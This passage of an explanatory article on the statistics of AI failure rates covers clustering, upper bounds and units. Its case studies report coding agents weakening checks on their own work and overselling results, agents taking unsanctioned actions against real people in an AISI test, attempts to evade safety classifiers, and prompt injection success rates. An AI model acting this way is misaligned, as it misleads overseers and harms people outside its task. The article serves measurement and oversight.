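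Coverage for the plain cluster bootstrap stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Anglin added an imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling, which raised coverage to 91.7% at 20 people. Also resampling each person's texts, a *hierarchical bootstrap*, raised it to 94.7%, but this made the intervals wider than necessary when each person had only about three texts. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap with the imaginary person in that case, and both corrections when people supply more texts.

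| Method | Interval for the five users |
| --- | --- |
| Sessions treated as independent | 9% to 31% |
| Miller's formula with multiplier 1.96 | −3% to 43% |
| Linearized variance with the t multiplier | −16% to 56% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 2% to 46% |
| Beta-binomial with the priors of Bowyer and colleagues | 8% to 55% |
| Wilson interval with both corrections | 4% to 62% |

The corrected Wilson interval seems the best default for an ordinary audit with few users, since it needs no prior and very little computation. The auditor can get the effective sample size by dividing R̂(1 − R̂) by the linearized variance. This is safer than calculating the design effect from the mean number of sessions per user. Anglin accepts that approximation, but it understates the loss of precision when a few users account for most of the sessions. Anglin's simulations of nested data cover only one failure rate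 and one ICC, so they are weak evidence about failures that occur in 1% of sessions.

### Upper bounds for rare failures

If reviewers find no failures, the usual standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval, which wrongly suggests certainty. A direct calculation gives a useful bound. If sessions fail independently with probability p, the chance that n sessions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

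p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 3.0. After 300 clean sessions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval leaves out only 2.5%, so it is about 3.7/n. If reviewers find one failure, the one-sided bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The n in this rule has to be the effective sample size. For 2,000 clean sessions from 20 users, using the session count as n gives a bound of 0.15%. At an ICC of 0.05, the effective sample size is 336 and the bound is 0.9%. The second bound is a cautious approximation, since the design effect describes variances, not the chance of seeing no failures. An exact calculation gives 0.4% if users' failure rates follow a beta distribution, and 0.8% if some users share one failure rate and the rest never have a failure.

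An auditor can't estimate the ICC from a sample without failures, because the sample shows no differences between users, and so has to assume a value. The worst case is a failure that affects all of a user's sessions or none of them, such as a tool that doesn't work on one operating system. The 2,000 sessions then count as only 20 observations, one per user, and the upper bound is 14%. An auditor looking for this kind of failure should read a few sessions from each of many users and publish the number of users beside the bound.

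### Several rates from one sample

An auditor can compute several rates from one design by changing y, x and the weights. Large online experiments routinely compute several rates this way. Deng and colleagues report that most of Microsoft's experiments that assign users to treatments have both user-level and page-level metrics.

Suppose an auditor draws 91 of the 1,000 users in the example week, and reviewers read up to four sessions from each. The sample includes 82 light users and 9 heavy users. Reviewers read all 164 of the light users' sessions and 36 of the heavy users' 180 sessions. They find 16 failed sessions from light users and 4 from heavy users, each with one failing step. Every sampled user has a weight of 1,000/91, or about 11. Each light user's session has the same weight, but each heavy user's session that was read has a weight of about 55, because reviewers read only one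 in five.

| Rate | y | x | Weight | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session failure rate | 1 if the session failed | 1 | session's | 10.5% |
| Step failure rate | failing steps | steps | session's | 0.34% |
| Average of users' session failure rates | share of the user's sessions read that failed | 1 | user's | 9.9% |

Without weights, the estimated step failure rate would be 0.58%, because the sample contains too few of the heavy users' long sessions. All three standard errors come from the same 91 users, with a different set of residuals for each rate.

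Adding a row for the user failure rate, with y equal to 1 if reviewers found any failure for that user, would give an estimate that is too low, because reviewers read only four of each heavy user's 20 sessions. If sessions fail independently, four sessions contain a failure for 34% of heavy users, while all 20 contain one for 88%. Light users' y values are correct, since reviewers read all their sessions. Across all users, reviewers would find a failure for about 21% on average, compared with a true rate of 26%. Weights can't correct this, because the errors are in the heavy users' y values.

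The simplest remedy is to read the remaining 144 sessions of the nine heavy users. If that is too much work, the share of users found with a failure is a lower bound on average, and a model can fill in the rest. Under a beta-binomial model with parameters α and β, the chance that a user gets through n sessions without a failure is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

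The answer depends heavily on the ICC, as the earlier drop from 88% to 67% for heavy users showed, but four sessions per user provide little information about the ICC's true value. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for *pass@K*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in K attempts. They suggest a hierarchical model and say it is unclear how to build a standard interval.

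### Comparing two releases with the same users

When a company assigns releases to users at random, each user usually has only one release, and the variance of the difference between the two releases' failure rates is the sum of the variances of those rates. Both variances have to account for clustering by user even if the rate is per session, as *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) also warns.

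If the same users work with both releases, the auditor can compare each user with themselves. Let eᵢ and Xᵢ be the residual and count under each release. The variance of the difference is then

k/(k − 1) × Σdᵢ², with dᵢ = eᵢ(old)/ΣXᵢ(old) − eᵢ(new)/ΣXᵢ(new).

Suppose the five users from before each run ten more sessions with a new release and have 1, 0, 0, 4 and 1 failures. The failure rate drops from 20% to 12%. The difference of 8 points has a standard error of 6.6 points because the same users ran both releases. With different users for each release, the standard error would be 15 points. Comparing each user's results across the two releases removes most of the effect of user 4, who has the most failures under both.

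The interval is still wide, from −10 to 26 points. If the spread of the users' differences is typical, an audit would need about 30 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 8 points.

Miller recommends paired comparisons for benchmarks, where two models answer the same questions, and gives the general relation

paired variance = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation.

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half. Models compared on a benchmark answer the same questions, but a user rarely gives two releases the same task, so the correlation in an audit depends on how similar the user's projects and habits are across releases. Someone who used only one release can stay in the calculation, with a residual of zero for the other, but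 doesn't contribute to the variance reduction from pairing.

Pairing doesn't remove differences between the periods when people used each release. If everyone switched on the same day, users had more experience by the time they tried the new release and may have been working on different tasks. Randomly assigning a release to each session, or to each week of a user's work, would separate the effect of the release from the effect of time.

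## Checking the unit behind a published failure rate

Most published failure rates come without the data behind them. A reader can still work out what a figure supports by looking for seven things:

1. The numerator: which event the reviewers counted, and whether they counted events or units with at least one event.
2. The denominator: which unit they divided by, and whether the failure could have happened in every one of those units.
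3. The unit drawn: sessions, users or organizations, and whether anyone drew them at random.
4. The number of clusters: how many users, repositories or test environments supplied the data.
5. The largest cluster's share, both of the units and of the failures.
6. The time period, for any rate per user or per organization.
7. The variance method: whether the interval, if there is one, treats the units as independent or accounts for the clusters.

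A reader can sometimes work out a missing item. For example, 3,000 attempts at 100 per test environment must come from about 30 environments. If a report gives the number of clusters but its interval doesn't account for them, the reader can apply the design effect with an ICC of 0.05 and then 0.2 to see how much wider the interval might be.

Many reports don't provide even the first two items. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about AI models, Kaur (2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*) found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none with the information on dependence needed to interpret such a rate.

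### Severe misbehavior in 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organization Transluce, has two headline figures. Severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, occurred in 1.9% of *SWE-chat* sessions, and severe overselling occurred in 1.8%.

Both numerators count sessions. A case was severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code in production. One model judged every session, and a second model tried to argue against each severe verdict. The second model could remove false alarms but couldn't add cases the first had missed, and the first was instructed to treat unclear evidence as not severe. If the transcripts are typical, the rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. One session can contain both behaviors, so the two rates can't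 simply be added, and the share of sessions with at least one behavior lies between 1.9% and 3.7%.

The denominator is less clear. The 8,600 sessions include some of Transluce's own coding work as well as public sessions from *SWE-chat*. The introduction gives the rates for *SWE-chat* sessions, but the conclusion gives the same rates for all the transcripts. Many sessions also had no review or monitoring for the agent to evade. If only a quarter of all sessions had any, the rate of severe evasion among those would be 7.6%.

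Transluce doesn't give the number of users or repositories, and it states both rates without an interval. It does say that one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. That user's share is enough for a rough estimate of the uncertainty.

If all 8,600 sessions are in the denominator, 1.9% is about 163 sessions. Suppose 80 of them belong to this user, who ran 500 sessions in total. At the overall rate, 500 sessions would have produced 9.5 severe cases, so the user's residual, the excess over that expected count, is 70.5. In the linearized variance formula, that residual alone gives a standard error of 70.5/8,600, or 0.8 percentage points. If the 8,600 sessions were independent, the standard error would be 0.15 points.

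The effective sample size is then about 270, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 4.3%. If the sessions were independent, the interval would be 1.6% to 2.2%. Without this user, the rate would be about 1%. The wider interval is only approximate because it depends heavily on one user and treats these users as a random sample of developers.

Transluce warns against comparing models because each was used in a different, non-random subset of the sessions. People choose different models for different tasks, and some tasks have more checks to evade. If the user with half the severe cases mostly used one model, that model would look much worse for reasons that may have little to do with the model itself. Transluce suggests replaying the same tasks with each model instead.

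The figures support the claim that severe evasion and severe overselling each occurred in roughly one in fifty of the sessions studied. They don't show what share of developers encountered either behavior or which model is safest.

### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cybersecurity test in which some agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. The breakdown by model can be calculated from the report's figures.

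| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The 19 is a count of events, so it depends on how AISI divided a long chain of activity into separate actions. The 8% is a share of runs, so it depends on how many runs each model had. If every model had run equally often and each model's results had stayed the same, the share would have been 3.4%. Only the count by model shows that Mythos 5 took 89% of the actions in 35% of the runs.

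News reports led with different figures. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) gives the number of actions in its headline and the number of runs further down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* opens with 10 of 122 runs. The second figure is more useful because it has a denominator, though it doesn't show how the models differed.

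The 122 runs were not independent in Kaur's sense, which requires each repetition to start again from the beginning with nothing carried over. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material, which later agents found and used. AISI stresses that the 19 cases were not separate incidents, and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. A standard interval for 10 of 122 runs, 4.5% to 14.4%, assumes independence and so does not apply here.

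No correction for clustering can fix this interval, because the agents shared the same internet and any run could affect later ones. A claim about cybersecurity tests in general would rest on a sample of one test. Some runs of that test also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The figures therefore show that these agents could behave this way under those conditions, but not how often customers' agents do. Most of the observed actions came from one model.

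### Four flagged prompts out of 328

A model card is a developer's description of a model and its tests. Kaur examines one for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and compared its responses with a fixed refusal. For four prompts, its response counted as more harmful than the refusal.

Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would want to know.

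The rate per response can't be calculated exactly because the number of harmful responses is missing. If a prompt counts as flagged when at least one of its five responses is harmful, the four prompts contain between 4 and 20 harmful responses, which puts the rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, the model behaved badly in about half of the sampled responses in one flagged case. If that means two or three of the five, the range narrows to between 0.3% and 1.1%.

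Even this range depends on the rule for flagging a prompt. If a prompt needed three harmful responses out of five, the other 324 prompts could each have up to two harmful responses without being flagged. The total could then be anywhere from 12 to 668, or 0.7% to 41% of responses, so a reader needs the rule as well as the counts. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would give the exact rate even without the rule, and would let the reader calculate the ICC.

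Even with the better denominator, the result would not be the failure rate in everyday use, because the sample would still consist of prompts people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

### Developers who publish two units

OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT in two units, and they show what a second unit adds. The figures concern chat rather than agents, and the first set counts signs of distress in users' messages, not failures by the model.

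OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the following shares.

| Sign in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Only the user rate can be turned into a number of people. The news site The Decoder multiplied 0.07% by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people a week. Multiplying that by 52 would not give the number of people in a year, because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

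Together, the two rates also say something about concentration. By the same identity that links steps to sessions, the mean number of flagged messages per affected user is

mean messages per user × share of messages flagged / share of users affected.

For psychosis or mania, the average number of flagged messages per affected user is one-seventh of the mean number of messages per user. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, affected users would average about five flagged messages each. But the 0.01% is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the average could be from about two to eight.

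The same calculation doesn't work for suicidal intent because the two figures use different definitions. The user figure (0.15%) covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. The difference between them is therefore not due to the unit alone.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms from its detection system. A system that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce a message rate of 0.01% even if no user showed any sign of psychosis or mania.

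The second example is a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which shows errors per claim and per response.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
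| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The error rate for o3 is 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking when measured per claim, but 4.6 times when measured per response. Compared with GPT-4o, o3 has a marginally lower error rate per claim and a slightly higher one per response. These differences are too small to rank the two models without confidence intervals, but o3 makes more claims per response (about 8.8, against 7.8 for GPT-4o), which gives it more chances to be wrong.

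The first rate includes every incorrect claim and the second only major ones, so severity changes along with the unit. If gpt-5-thinking's errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one incorrect claim. The reported 4.8% is much lower, but the chart doesn't show how much of the gap comes from excluding minor errors and how much from several errors occurring in the same response. A third column with the share of responses containing any incorrect claim would separate the two.

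### Rates per completion, attempt and conversation

Anthropic monitors how its staff use new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the same bound for a somewhat different list of behaviors.

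Transluce's 1.9% is at least 190 times as high as this rate, but it is a share of sessions, and each session contains many completions. If a completion is one model call, and sessions average 56 calls, as in the Copilot data, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean up to 0.56% of sessions. The difference in units could therefore account for a factor of up to 56. Differences in users, tasks and definitions could account for the rest, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's staff have better-behaved agents. The shared bound doesn't show that the two models are equally safe either, since one could have a rate of 0.009% and the other 0.0001%.

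The number of attempts matters just as much for *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. According to figures VentureBeat took from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a single attempt against an agent using a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, while 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have reached 79%, and 200 would almost always have produced at least one success. The attempts were evidently far from independent, probably because some situations were much harder to attack than others.

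Such rates are comparable only if they come from the same test and the same number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These two rates can be compared with each other, but not with the 17.8%. Opus 5 also had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the rule for samples without failures gives an upper bound of 2.3% for similar scenarios.

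Counting attempts can also make a sample look larger than it is. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and based each rate on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the attacker used all 100 in each environment, those attempts came from only about 22 to 32 environments. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 1.9% against Sonnet 4.5. Even if every attempt were independent, the 0.5-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±0.7 points.

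Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial because each attempt builds on the last. This is the right unit for claims about whether an attacker eventually succeeds. A per-attempt rate is still a valid way to describe the campaign, as long as its confidence interval is calculated from the variation between environments.

Sometimes the numerator and denominator have different units. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Dividing the second figure by the first gives less than one in 10,000, but this is not the failure rate per trajectory, because one conversation may contain several trajectories and many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the monitor. The figures are still useful for describing how many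 alerts reviewers had to handle.

### Faults that recur

Several of these problems leave signs that a reader can find quickly.

| Fault | Sign in the report | What to look for next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events presented without exposure | A count of incidents in the headline | The number of runs or sessions, and how many had at least one incident |
| Mismatched units | Different nouns above and below the line, such as conversations and trajectories | A count of failures in the denominator's unit |
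| Units that couldn't fail | A rate for all sessions, when the failure needs a special condition | The number of sessions that met the condition |
| Few clusters | Thousands of attempts, with a fixed number per task or environment | The number of tasks or environments |
| One dominant cluster | A remark about one user or repository in the limitations | The rate without it |
| Missing period | "X% of users", with no week or month | The dates and the rule for who counts as active |
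| Zero treated as proof | "0%" or "no cases found" | The number of independent units, for an upper bound |
| Two changes at once | A different definition for each unit | The same definition in both units |

An auditor can prevent most of these faults with one complete sentence. For the earlier sample of 91 users from the example week, it could read:

> An estimated 10.5% of sessions in the audited week contained at least one failure (95% interval 6.5% to 16.4%, with users as clusters). The estimate is based on 200 reviewed sessions, 20 of which failed, from 91 users drawn at random from all 1,000 active users. No active user ran more than 0.5% of the week's sessions.

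The interval assumes that one light user had two failed sessions and that no other user had more than one. The estimate differs from 20/200 because of the weights, so the auditor should publish those too. If privacy rules allow, the auditor can publish a table with one row per reviewed session, listing a random user code, the number of steps, the number of failing steps, the session verdict and the weight. Readers can then recalculate the rate in another unit.
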